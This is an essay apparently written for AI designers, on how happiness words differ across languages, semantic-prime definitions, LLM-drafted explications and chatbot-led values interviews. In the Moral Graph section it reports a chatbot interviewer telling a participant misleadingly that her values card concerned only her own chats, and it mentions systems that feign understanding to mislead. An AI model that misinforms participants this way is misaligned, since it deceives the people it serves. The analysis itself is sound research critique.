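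The lines about control are potentially the most important for an AI designer. In both English senses, things happen as the person wants and the person can do as they want. Neither idea appears in the French or Russian explications. If an AI assistant treats *bonheur* as "happiness", it may try to give people more choices, even though the French word is mainly about having been very fortunate.

Part of Wierzbicka's evidence comes from opposites. The opposites of "happiness" are "unhappiness" and "sadness", which are both feelings. The opposites of French *bonheur* are *malheur*, a misfortune that happens to someone, and *douleur*, pain. Russians contrast *sčast'e* with misfortune or woe, but not with sadness or pain. She infers that *sčast'e* always involves something that comes to a person from outside and is never purely a private feeling.

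Wierzbicka also tests the words on particular scenes. In one short story, the guests at a church wedding hug one another, and the author writes that happiness filled the air. She thinks a French author might choose *joie* (joy) but probably not *bonheur*, and that *sčast'e* would be even odder. In one sentence from the Russian National Corpus, a large collection of texts, an Englishman experiences *sčast'e* when he sits by the fire with a glass of brandy after a good hunt. Many Russians find this funny because the word is far too strong for the scene.

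Other sentences in the corpus often combine *sčast'e* with words for "full", "real" and "sharp". Wierzbicka uses the image of a full heart to support the line about wanting nothing more, and tentatively uses the sharpness to support the line about surprise.

This evidence is good enough to show that the words aren't interchangeable, but it gives weaker support for each line of their definitions. Many of the examples come from novels and a biography of Pasternak, and writers may use *sčast'e* more intensely than people do in conversation. Wierzbicka also relies on her own sense of what sounds odd. For instance, she says it would be stranger to speak of everyone's right to *sčast'e* than of a right to *bonheur*, but she doesn't count how often either phrase occurs, which would be quick to do with a corpus.

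She offers some remarks on the German word *Glück* but no explication. It often means luck, and its other uses are closer to *bonheur* than to "happiness". She argues that "happiness" also once meant a rare and very good feeling, but weakened in the 18th century to mean a good feeling that many people could have often, while *Glück* and its counterparts in most other European languages kept the older meaning. Her evidence is that Schopenhauer, Nietzsche and Freud doubted that people could achieve *Glück* or should aim for it, while many philosophers who wrote in English thought happiness was the purpose of life. This evidence is the weakest part of the comparison, since philosophers disagree for many reasons besides vocabulary, and the views of a few famous pessimists reveal little about how most Germans use the word.

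A difference in meaning can be hard to tell from a difference in expectations. Wierzbicka's *A cross-linguistic & cross-cultural perspective* (2004) quotes a novel in which a woman says she left her husband because they weren't happy together. Her Egyptian aunt replies, "Who's happy, child?" The two women may mean different things by "happy", or they may mean the same thing while the aunt expects less of marriage. In the second case, an analyst should write a cultural script about marriage rather than change the definition of "happy".

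### *Xìngfú* and *lykke*

The Chinese word *xìngfú* differs from "happiness" in another way. Ye (2014), in *The meaning of “happiness” (xìngfú) and “emotional pain” (tòngkŭ) in Chinese*, studied its use in five collections of Chinese texts and found that it is rooted in relationships. She loosely translates it as "a belief that one is loved and cared for". People show this love more through actions than words, and it is closely connected with *xiào*, or filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents.

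In Wierzbicka's account of "happiness", the thoughts are only about how things are going for oneself and what one can do. In Ye's account, a person with *xìngfú* also needs others who care about them. Suppose a widow in Chengdu is healthy, has enough money and can spend her days as she likes, but her children never visit. She might well be happy in the English sense if this is how she wants to live. It is doubtful that she has *xìngfú* in Ye's sense, and an AI assistant that suggested a new hobby would not address what she lacks.

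Some scholars make *xìngfú* sound less distinctive. Wielander, introducing a volume on happiness in China, cites Hsu's division of it into a good mood, a good life and a meaningful life, and remarks that Western researchers study all three. Both accounts could be right if *xìngfú* has several senses, or if Chinese speakers think being cared for is the main thing that makes a life good. To decide between them, an analyst could look for sentences in which people without close relationships call themselves *xìngfú*, and ask other speakers whether those sentences sound natural.

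Chinese also has more than one word that could translate "happy". NSM Approach's *(E) xìngfú 幸福*, part of an online bibliography, lists a 1995 thesis by Paweł Kornacki that analyses *kuàilè* and *gāoxìng* as well as *xìngfú*. A survey translator has to choose one of these words, and that choice partly determines what Chinese respondents think about when they answer.

Danish raises a related problem because Denmark usually does very well in international happiness rankings. In the volume that Goddard and Ye introduce, Carsten Levisen argues that Danes don't usually think about their lives in terms of the English concept of happiness. They use *lykke* and related words, and he writes cultural scripts to connect these with a Danish philosophy of life. If he is right, Danes may still have very good lives, but a designer can't learn what a good life is for them from Denmark's happiness ranking.

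### Asking about a good life

Replacing "happiness" with a more general phrase doesn't necessarily help. In *What makes a Good Life?*, Wierzbicka (2009) argues that the question in her title is barely translatable into many languages, and that "How can one live well?" is closer to what most cultures would understand by it.

The list of primes helps explain why, since it includes LIVE and GOOD but not the noun "life". The English question treats a life as a thing that can be good or bad, and assumes that certain ingredients make it good. A language might have no ordinary way to say this, even though its speakers can easily say that someone lives well. "Well" causes no difficulty because it is another form of GOOD. Russian, for example, has both an adjective and an adverb for this prime.

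This affects how researchers collect values. A free-listing heading such as "things that make a life good here" would work in English but might not translate. Researchers could instead ask, "When people here live well, how do they live?" Some people may take this to mean a comfortable life and others a virtuous one, but the interviewer can ask which they mean, and either way they will have answered in their own terms.

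### Disputes about the method

Critics doubt that the primes are universal. In *Semantic frames as an empirical metalanguage for linguistic analysis*, Boas accepts that NSM has worked for parts of the vocabulary of several dozen languages, but points out that nobody has fully described all the world's languages. He cites the linguist Stephen Levinson's doubt that every language has clear counterparts of THINK and FEEL. Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, is a more specific counterexample. Daniel Everett reports that it has no separate words for "one", "two" or "many", although other linguists dispute some of his claims about it.

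NSM linguists can reply that a language doesn't need a separate word for each prime, because one word can have two senses. This is reasonable, since English speakers also use "feel" for both emotion and touch. But it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because an analyst determined to find a prime can usually find a word with a suitable sense. Goddard and Wierzbicka have published a list of 150 sentences for finding the primes in a new language, which makes the search a little more objective. If speakers have no natural way to say a sentence, that is evidence against the prime it tests.

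This dispute matters less to an AI designer because her primes need to exist only in the languages she is working with, not in all 7,000. Goddard and Ye estimate that explaining emotion words takes between a third and a half of the list, or about 22 to 33 primes, and any one explication uses fewer. A designer can check those with a few bilingual speakers before she starts. If Pirahã has no word for MANY, an explication that uses MANY won't work in Pirahã but could still work in Danish.

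A more serious objection is that there is no fixed rule for choosing between explications. Wierzbicka's explication of happiness as a state has the person thinking that "some" good things are happening, while Goddard and Ye's explication of "happy" has "many" good things. Both could be right, since one is about a noun and the other about an adjective, but neither text explains why the words should differ on this point. The difference matters for an AI system, which might have to decide whether someone with one great joy and a lot of troubles is happy.

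The list of primes has changed too. Wierzbicka's original proposal in 1972 had 13, and she now puts the number at about 65. Her table in *What's wrong with «Happiness Studies»?* contains 63, and Goddard and Ye's later table adds LITTLE and DON'T WANT. DON'T WANT was among the original 13 but was then left off the list for 15 years. Boas objects that NSM has no exact criteria for adding or dropping a prime. If analysts could add one whenever they met a difficult word, the claim that a small set is enough would mean little.

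Boas also argues that analysts rely too heavily on their own intuition, and that few people have tested whether ordinary speakers agree with the results. The first charge is somewhat unfair to the work on happiness, since Wierzbicka quotes dozens of real sentences and Ye used five corpora, though an analyst can still choose corpus examples that suit a definition. The second charge is stronger, because neither practice tests the finished explication on people who had no part in writing it.

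Some of Boas's examples are less convincing. He criticises Al-Hammadi and Yagi's explications of "stroll" and "jog", in which a stroller feels something good and a jogger wants to be healthy. As he points out, people also stroll for their health, and someone can jog across a park just to look under a picnic table. But NSM already has rules against such errors, though people evidently still publish them. The explications contain "slow", "fast" and "healthy", which aren't primes, and substituting the definition of "jog" into the picnic-table sentence would have exposed the mistake. Boas also illustrates the method with an explication of "think", although THINK is a prime and NSM linguists hold that nobody can define it.

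He prefers frame semantics, which Charles Fillmore developed. A frame is a type of situation together with its participants. The verb "comply", for example, evokes a situation in which someone's behaviour does or doesn't conform to a rule. In FrameNet, a Berkeley project, one group of researchers drafts a frame using dictionaries, corpora and their own intuitions. A second group then tries to label the participants in real sentences, usually 10 to 20 for each sense of a word. If the sentences keep failing to fit, the two groups meet and revise the frame. FrameNet now has about 1,200 frames, which cover more than 13,000 word senses.

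This procedure is easier for other researchers to repeat than one analyst's search for the right paraphrase. It also shows how related words fit together, which separate explications don't. But frame descriptions use ordinary English words such as "norm" and "protagonist". Boas doesn't regard this as a problem, because frame semantics isn't meant to be universal and researchers can adapt frames for each language. For someone defining *xìngfú*, however, these descriptions would bring back the English concepts they were trying to keep out.

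She can combine the two by applying FrameNet's working method to explications written in NSM's vocabulary. Two analysts write explications separately and compare them. Other speakers then read sentences that neither analyst has seen, with the word removed, and use only the explication to decide where the word belongs. If they often choose wrongly, the analysts revise the explication. Boas himself suggests that groups develop explications together, and says that NSM is compatible with corpus research.

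Goddard and Ye defend explications as hypotheses, which analysts have often revised. A clear definition that turns out to be wrong is more useful than none, because others can see what to correct. This is a good defence for linguists, who can publish a better version later, but it is less reassuring once millions of people are using a model trained on the first version. The designer should therefore record which lines of an explication have strong support and which are guesses, and try out rival versions before training.

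### The survey researchers' answer

Wierzbicka concludes that it is naive to think every language has a word for happiness, or that answers in different languages can be combined into a reliable happiness index. Goddard and Ye are more moderate. They agree that self-reports are the foundation of happiness research, and object mainly to treating the words in those reports as if they were English.

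Ruut Veenhoven, the Dutch sociologist who founded the World Database of Happiness, disputes the charge about language. He argues that if differences in the meaning of "happiness" distorted the results, a different question should produce a different ranking of countries. He compared three kinds of question, which asked how happy people were, how satisfied they were with life, and where they stood on a ladder like Cantril's. The rankings were almost identical. He also argues that very few people answer "don't know", as they presumably would if the question made no sense to them.

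These are good arguments against the idea that national differences are mere accidents of translation. Countries at the top of the list don't change places with those at the bottom because a translator picked a different word. But similar rankings can still hide differences that matter. Suppose that the averages on two questions have a correlation of 0.95 across countries, and that each has a standard deviation of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. The part of a country's score on one question that the other doesn't predict then has a standard deviation of

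1.1 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.34 points

That is a little below 0.4 points, which is roughly the effect of losing a job. The similarity also doesn't establish measurement invariance, because a modesty norm could lower all three scores. People can also answer a question readily but misunderstand what it is about.

Switzerland provides another test, because people there speak different languages but share a government and an economy. Ronald Inglehart found that German-, French- and Italian-speaking Swiss all reported higher satisfaction than people in the neighbouring countries that share their languages, so country seems to matter more than language here. But this is a weak test of Wierzbicka's theory, because the comparison didn't include English. She thinks English changed in the 18th century while most other European languages kept the older meaning, so she would have no reason to expect a large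 difference between German and French speakers.

Some psychologists accept much of her criticism. Lomas, in *Positive cross-cultural psychology*, acknowledges that researchers often presented ideas as universal after testing them mainly on affluent American students. He thinks this limits how widely the results apply but doesn't invalidate the research.

As in Thin's distinction, Veenhoven asks how happy people are, and a rough match between words may be enough to answer that. Wierzbicka asks what people mean by a word such as *sčast'e*, which no ranking can show. Someone could test their disagreement more directly by randomly assigning people fluent in both English and Russian to answer in one language or the other. If Wierzbicka is right, people answering in Russian should be less likely to say they often feel *sčast'e* than people answering in English are to say they often feel happy,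 even though the two groups' lives are going equally well.

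## Having a language model draft the definitions

A linguist may need weeks or months to write a single explication. A language model can draft one in seconds, so a designer with forty local words to define may want to use one. *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) is the first study of how good such drafts are. The researchers gave models an English word with two to five example sentences and asked for a paraphrase in semantic primes.

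### Training on filtered drafts

There were too few expert explications to train on, and most had licences that prevented reuse in an open data set, so the researchers had one model write the training data and other models grade it. They took 88,078 word senses from WordNet, an English database that groups words by meaning. Small language models wrote most of the example sentences from WordNet's definitions, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote more than 440,000 candidate explications.

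Each candidate received a score out of 100. Most scored between 10 and 20, and fewer than 15% reached the cut-off of 35. The researchers kept at most two explications per word sense, which left about 44,000 entries. They used 43,000 of these to train two small open models from Meta's Llama family, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They named the trained models DeepNSM-1B and DeepNSM-8B and tested them on 149 other hand-picked words.

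### How the scoring works

One part of the score, legality, measures how closely a text keeps to the primes:

legality = 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words

A molecule here is any word that is neither a prime nor on a standard list of common words such as "the". Primes made up 63.9% of the words in DeepNSM-8B's explications, and molecules made up 10.4%. The formula therefore gives 10 × (0.639 − 0.104) = 5.35, which rounds to the published 5.4.

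A program can calculate this instantly, but it only recognises word forms. "Above" is a prime in "the sky is above the ground" but not in "I am above this work", yet it counts the same in both. The formula also ignores the grammar of primes, so a random string of them would get a perfect 10. The list of common words includes "should", so a draft definition of a value word could rely on an English idea of obligation with almost no effect on its score.

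The other part imitates the linguist's substitution test. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, writes an ambiguous passage with the target word masked. A second model, the grader, then estimates the probability of the missing word under several conditions:

1. The grader sees the passage without the explication, then with it. A good explication should make the word much easier to guess.
2. The researchers remove the last line of the explication, then the last two. The probability should fall, because a good explication has no spare lines.
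3. They restore the explication and remove one sentence of the passage, then two. The probability should hold up if the explication contains what the grader needs.

The score combines the changes in the logarithm of that probability:

substitution = Δ(explication added) − Δ(lines removed) + Δ(sentences removed)

Suppose the explication raises the probability from 0.1% to 10%. The first term is then ln(100), or 4.6. If removing a line lowers the log probability by 0.5 on average, and removing a sentence lowers it by 0.3, the score is 4.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.8. The researchers cap this score at 40 and average it over four passages and three graders. The total score is twice the sum of legality and substitution, or 0 if the text contains the word it is meant to define.

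### A narrow lead

| Source of the text | Legality | Substitution | Circular texts | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet definitions | −4.7 | 12.14 | 10.0% | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 2.3 | 7.86 | 2.0% | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.1 | 6.40 | 2.7% | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 6.95 | 1.3% | 22.9 |
| DeepNSM-1B | 5.1 | 7.02 | 5.4% | 23.2 |
| DeepNSM-8B | 5.4 | 7.34 | 3.3% | 24.6 |

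Matching GPT-4o is impressive for such small models, but DeepNSM-8B's lead is only 1.7 points on a scale that goes up to 100. Before the penalty for circular texts, about two thirds of its advantage comes from using more primes and fewer molecules. Its average score is also well below 35, the cut-off for its own training data. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model a designer should use today.

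Baartmans and colleagues selected the training data with the same formula and graders that they used in the test. Selection clearly raised the score. A version of DeepNSM-8B trained on unselected candidates reached 22.2, the same as Gemini, which had written those candidates. Finding out whether the definitions also improved requires another standard. The researchers used a blind ranking, in which DeepNSM-8B came first 33% of the time, GPT-4o 28%, Gemini 21% and DeepNSM-1B 13%. This gives the score some support, though they don't state how many people did the ranking or who they were.

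### Why dictionary definitions won on substitution

WordNet's ordinary definitions helped the graders guess the missing word far more than any explication did, scoring 12.14 against DeepNSM-8B's 7.34. Untrained Llama 8B also scored higher than DeepNSM-8B. Baartmans and colleagues call these results misleading because such texts use few primes and often repeat the target word, which amounts to cheating.

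The published figures don't support the part about repetition. Circular texts get a total score of 0, so the total depends only on the other definitions. If the circular tenth had inflated the substitution average, the remaining 90% would have a lower average and the total would suffer. But if the remaining definitions were just as good as the circular ones, the total should be

0.9 × 2 × (12.14 − 4.7) = 13.4

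which is exactly the published figure. Llama 8B also produced fewer circular texts than DeepNSM-8B. The check for circularity only looks for forms of the target word, so it could miss close relatives, such as "sorry words" in a Llama explication of "apologize". Still, repetition of the target word doesn't explain the gap.

The formula may favour short definitions. Removing the only line of a one-line definition removes all the help it gave, so the second term would add a bonus of half the original gain. If the researchers applied the formula this way, the bonus could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it, since dividing 12.14 by 1.5 to remove the bonus still leaves 8.1.

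The point about primes is a better explanation, but it hardly seems like cheating. A definition of "elbow" that can use "joint" and "forearm" is more informative than one limited to "part", "body" and "move". Losing some detail may be acceptable if it makes the definition translatable, but an explication can follow the rules of NSM and still leave out much of what a word means.

### Translation there and back

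To test how much translation changes the texts, the researchers used Google Translate to translate each one into a language with little training data and then back into English. They compared the two English versions using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100, and a model's estimate of how similar the versions were in meaning.

The gain in BLEU was largest in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, where WordNet definitions scored 35.1 and DeepNSM-8B's explications scored 55.6. Similarity of meaning rose from 79.6 to 91.7. In Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, BLEU rose only from 19.6 to 23.3. DeepNSM-8B's explications also did better than dictionary definitions in the other three languages Baartmans and colleagues tested, Alur, Dinka and Abkhaz. Most of the benefit seems to come from the simple vocabulary and not from the special training, because Gemini's explications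 scored slightly higher than DeepNSM-8B's in Kinyarwanda, at 56.3.

This is back-translation, which compares English with English, a weakness it also has when used for questionnaires. Google Translate could turn "feel" into a Kinyarwanda word that only means touching, then turn that word back into "feel", and the score would be perfect. No Kinyarwanda speaker had to read the explication. Linguists may not have settled on the right Kinyarwanda words for the primes either. NSM Approach has a selection of prime tables covering 27 languages, but none of these five. The result is a reason to try explications with Kinyarwanda speakers, but it is weak evidence that the speakers would understand them correctly.

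### From elbows to value words

Some of the errors in the published examples were serious. DeepNSM-1B placed the elbow where the hand touches the body, and described rough things as having no small bumps, which would make them smooth. GPT-4o's explication of "elbow" mentioned legs, probably because some example sentences were about dogs and horses. For "hypothesis", the researchers preferred Gemini's draft to DeepNSM-8B's because DeepNSM-8B's left out that the test depends on whether certain things happen.

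These mistakes are easy to spot because readers know what an elbow is. A designer who doesn't speak Chinese would find it much harder to notice a reversed line in an explication of *xìngfú*, and the line would be worded as simply and confidently as the correct ones.

In the study, no speaker of another language judged whether a definition of a value word from their culture was right. The target words came from an English database, one model wrote the candidate definitions, and other models decided which to keep. Baartmans and colleagues warn that people should verify the explications before any authoritative use, and that extending the method from English to smaller languages could carry over English habits in how the primes are used.

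The substitution test would probably become less reliable there too, where a designer most needs help with definitions. A grader can only recognise a word that appeared in its training data, and a Guarani term may appear mainly in English texts that translate it as "happiness". An explication of "happiness" would then score higher than a more accurate one, because it would make the Guarani word easier to guess.

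*Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) reports that models account less well for a word's different senses when they write definitions in simplified language. Definitions written in semantic primes may also carry this risk, since primes are about as simple as language gets. If a local word can mean both a pleasant evening and a well-run household, a model may blend the two or define only one.

### Primes inside language models

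Two studies from July 2026 apply semantic primes to emotion. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the primes inside four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to an idea. They can then shift the numbers along that direction to test whether this changes what the model writes.

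The study reports that the primes can be recovered this way. In the one model used for the main comparison, pushing along a direction built from primes changed emotion about three times as strongly, and twice as selectively, as pushing along the best direction built from appraisals. (Appraisal theories explain emotions by how people judge events, for instance as pleasant or under their control.) In that model, an explication was also interchangeable with the emotion it described.

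If larger models work the same way, explications could be a good format for giving them definitions. But this evidence doesn't establish whether the primes are universal, since a model trained on huge amounts of English could learn GOOD and WANT as English ideas. For work across cultures, it would be more useful to know whether a model distinguishes the explications of "happiness" and *bonheur*, which differ by only a few lines, or treats both as happiness.

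In *Faithful by Definition*, Xing and Cambria (2026) use explications to classify emotions. They trained a model to turn a description of an event into an explication with twelve slots. Fixed rules copied from published semantic definitions then determine the emotion from the explication alone. The system labeled only 33% of a small test set correctly, or 48% of the cases where it gave an answer. They report no significant difference in accuracy between this system and an ordinary model that gives no such account of its decisions.

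A reader can trace a wrong label to a particular line of the explication and compare that line with the original description. The method guarantees only that the label follows from the explication. The model may still have misread the event, and the published definitions behind the rules may be wrong. A designer can use line-by-line checking without relying on the labels.

### Who should do what

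Drafting is only part of what makes explications slow, and a model can't replace the time spent with speakers. It can help the analyst reach good questions for them sooner. For the word that the woman in the farming village used about her sister's house, they could divide the usual steps like this:

1. Speakers provide the example sentences. If a model makes up the examples from a dictionary, English ideas get in before the definition has begun.
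2. The analyst separates the word's senses and checks the primes with speakers.
3. The model writes about ten explications of one sense. The analyst gives it the speakers' sentences without a one-word English translation, which it might otherwise define instead. A program marks every word that isn't a prime, including those on the list of common words.
4. The analyst looks for lines on which the drafts differ. If half of them require other people to be present, she needs a story about someone alone. The model can suggest stories, and a local speaker rewrites them so that they sound natural.
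5. Speakers who had no part in the drafting judge the stories and fill the gaps in sentences that the model hasn't seen.
6. The analyst revises the explication to fit their answers.

Ten drafts from one model probably share its mistakes, so even when they agree they are not ten independent opinions. The analyst should therefore also write stories that contradict lines found in every draft.

Sending sentences from fieldwork to a company's model may break the agreement with the community, so the analyst should ask first or run an open model, such as DeepNSM, on her own computer. Automatic scores can help her decide which drafts to read first, but she should drop a draft that speakers reject, even if it has the highest score.

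## Interviews conducted by a language model

A model that drafts definitions still depends on people for the words, so somebody has to interview them. One researcher doing four interviews a day would need about 80 years of working days to complete 80,000. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, in many languages, for little more than the cost of computing. Unlike a questionnaire, it can also follow up on an unexpected answer. Some people may also be franker with it. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that chatbot interviewers can reduce people's tendency to give respectable answers.

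The risk grows with scale because a model's habitual phrasing can affect every transcript, not just the few dozen that a human interviewer's would.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which a chatbot interviews people about a particular situation and writes a values card for each of them, a short record of what the person attends to when choosing by a given value. Participants then judge which values are wiser, and their judgements become the links of a moral graph.

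1. Choose a scenario. Researchers pick a question that people might ask an AI assistant and that has no obvious right answer. Their trial used three: a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, a parent whose 10-year-old won't do his homework, and someone who wants to know what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. Each participant picks one and says what ChatGPT should consider when it replies.
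2. Ask about choices. Most people start with a rule, a goal or a slogan. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, asks what they pay attention to when they choose by it. If they can't say, it can ask what good thing the rule protects, when they last lived by it, or what someone they admire would attend to.
3. Remove what is merely instrumental. The chatbot checks that each criterion matters to the person beyond the choice itself, as intimacy did for the woman choosing a restaurant and opening hours did not.
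4. Write the card. A second prompt turns the remaining criteria into a title, a short summary and a few lines on what to attend to. The participant can ask for changes.
5. Merge duplicates. Software looks for an existing card that seems to express the same value. If it finds one, the participant sees that card and says how well it fits.
6. Write stories. GPT-4 picks out related cards and writes stories in which an imaginary person moves from one value to another. In one story, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that the point was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity may lead there better.
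7. Vote. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the options. A link enters the graph if a majority agrees.
8. Rank. An algorithm called PageRank, originally designed to rank web pages, scores the values in each context.

Value A is "wiser" than value B here if someone who has learned to choose by A in a given context no longer needs B in that context, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with something else. Participants accepted the move from discipline to curiosity for this reason. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because someone who moved between those would only be caring about something different.

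### How indirect votes count

Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A in the same context. Nobody has compared D with B. A simple count gives A and D one vote each.

PageRank also considers how much support the losing value had. In simplified form, every value starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its total (the usual setting) to the value that people judged wiser:

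- B: 1
- A: 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85
- D: 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57

D comes first because the vote for A over B also counts indirectly for D. If another value, E, had received only one vote, over a value with no support, it would score 1.85. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals.

The researchers hope this will let the views of experienced people rank higher without anyone having to choose the experts in advance. In the trial, they found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value, appearing in 22% of these conversations. As the researchers added more votes, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count. This is encouraging, but it is one value on one topic, and the same 60 conversations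 produced 19 other values.

Indirect votes also make sense only if the judgements are transitive, meaning that if D improves on A and A improves on B, then D improves on B. This could fail if A improves on B in one respect and D improves on A in another, but D loses what people cared about in B. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step and needs more research.

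### The American trial

The trial recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes each and together produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. The chatbot helped 97% of them arrive at a values card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers sounded more ideological felt just as well represented as the rest.

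Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison exercises, each with 300 people, on a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. Their method scored higher on every relevant question about how people felt about the process. These ratings are impressive for a fifteen-minute session on subjects like abortion.

But satisfaction is weak evidence that a card is accurate. People tend to approve a polite summary of themselves, and the researchers could have tested this by also showing each person someone else's card. The merging step comes close to such a test. If about 485 people reached a card and merging left only 85, roughly four in five people probably ended up with a card first written for someone else. When asked, 95% said the merged card represented them well. Either Americans share many values, or the cards are general enough to suit almost anyone.

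Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants a mixture of cards and had them choose those that would be wise to apply in their scenario. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for that scenario and 38.3% of those written for the other two. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. However, a card that suits abortion, homework and rioters' weapons equally well might be too vague to guide an assistant in any of them, and the researchers criticise other methods for such vagueness.

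The 89% who thought their value had a fair position in the graph saw three cards: their own, one others had voted wiser and one others had voted less wise. An appendix describes the same 89% as endorsing the winning value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can accept a vote as fair without agreeing with the result.

The graph was also orderly, with only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is wiser than the next and the last is wiser than the first. But it links fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 values, though many of the other pairs would have been odd comparisons. GPT-4 selected the pairs and wrote stories meant to sound like gains in wisdom, so some of the order may come from GPT-4 rather than the participants.

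### Whose words are on the card

The one full transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published shows how hard it was, even in English, to keep to a person's own terms. It begins with the answer about abortion that they rated most ideological, from a Christian woman who wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder.

In one interview, the chatbot kept asking a woman what she paid attention to. She soon picked up its phrase, replying "I pay attention to how much things have changed." When it asked whether the things she attended to opened up new possibilities, she said they would open up new possibilities if she remembered to look to the Bible. An analyst who read only her side of the conversation might think she normally talked about her faith this way.

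Her card was called "Religious Adherence". One line mentions feelings of loyalty and blessing, though she had used neither word. She had talked about how scared she once was, how others would feel, and reading the Bible, but the card includes none of this.

One participant said the card was exactly right as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card concerned only ChatGPT's interactions with her, which was misleading because the study was collecting values for a shared graph. She said no. When the chatbot asked again, she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

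In the finished graph, the winning value on religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success because it is less ideological than the interviewee's starting point. Others may well find it easier to accept, but she had begun with a command from God, and many believers would not see personal growth as a clearer statement of what they meant.

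The conversation would probably go worse in a culture that GPT-4 had less information about. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that ChatGPT aligned strongly with American norms and adapted less well to others.

Changing the model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the method relies on Charles Taylor's view that people's values show in choices that express who they are. This view suits a woman thinking back to a decision she nearly made at college, but is awkward for a man whose father chose his wife. He may value the arrangement deeply, but if the chatbot asks what he paid attention to when choosing, he has no choice to describe. It is also unclear who could approve a card for *suma jakaña*, the Aymara term for the good life of a household.

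The stories also rest on the assumption that people become wiser by moving from one value to another. In cultures where wisdom means holding on to what one's elders taught, a story about outgrowing those teachings would describe a loss of wisdom. "Wiser" therefore needs to be defined as carefully in each language as the values themselves.

Klingefjord and colleagues have some answers to this. Their cards can include authority and tradition, and one from the trial is about whether the assistant can help someone find people with more wisdom and life experience. They argue that a single word such as "tradition" is too vague to guide a model. They also attach values to contexts, so the graph can include different values for a villager and a city-dweller.

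These replies show that the format can record respect for elders, but not that the interview would bring it out in someone who doesn't think of life as a series of personal choices. Even the card about experienced people describes them as a way for an individual to "get perspective", which is different from owing them obedience.

Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well the method works in very different countries, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They also concede that a convincing story might sway participants, and suggest replacing the generated stories with people's own accounts of how their values changed. This would be an improvement, because the same model currently generates the interview questions, cards and stories, and also checks for duplicates. If it misinterprets a value at the start, it will probably repeat the mistake at every later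 step.

### Judging a chatbot's account of oneself

Yun and colleagues studied more closely how people react when a model describes their values. Twenty people from varied cultural backgrounds texted a chatbot about their daily lives for a month, averaging 159 exchanges each. In a two-hour interview, they then judged three things the model had produced from these chats: a map of the topics that seemed to matter to them, answers it had written as if it were them to questions about values, and explanations of how it had reached its conclusions.

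By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Participants liked seeing themselves from the outside, and some noticed new connections between parts of their lives. They objected when the model gave too much weight to a passing remark, missed a cultural nuance or relied on a stereotype. In one example, the model inferred that a participant hadn't voted, partly because of a complaint about being bored at work on election day. Participants also accepted an imitation of themselves more readily if it was as emphatic as they would have been.

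The model also predicted how each person would answer a 57-question survey based on Schwartz's theory. Its predictions matched people's own answers moderately well overall, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. If a model interviewer has the same bias, it will tend to write cards about personal choice for people who care more about tradition. The sample is small, and Schwartz's categories are not the participants' own, but errors in this direction matter most for work across cultures.

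Most participants left convinced, even though the model had a consistent bias. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", where a system appears to understand people in order to mislead them. An interviewer that isn't trying to mislead anyone can still make a mistaken card sound perceptive, and the reader may then approve it.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a tougher test of a model's account of people's values than asking them whether they approve of it. Participants played a role-playing game about privacy, from which a model inferred what they cared about. A few days later they answered ten yes/no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer outside a café for a 50% discount. The researchers compared these answers with the model's predictions, and checked whether giving the model an anthropological framework improved the predictions. A flattering but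 inaccurate account should fail this test. The test still has limits, because GPT helped write the questions, and a model could predict who wants a discount without understanding what privacy means to them.

### Eighty thousand interviews

AI developers have begun to use language models to interview more people than any team of fieldworkers could. Anthropic built an interviewing tool from its assistant, Claude. As Anthropic describes it, researchers set a study's goals and revise an interview guide that Claude drafts. Claude then interviews people in their own languages and helps the researchers find themes. Anthropic first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists.

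A far larger study followed, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked everyone a set list of questions and made up follow-ups. One of the main questions was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each person's answer into one of nine main categories, and their worries into as many categories as applied.

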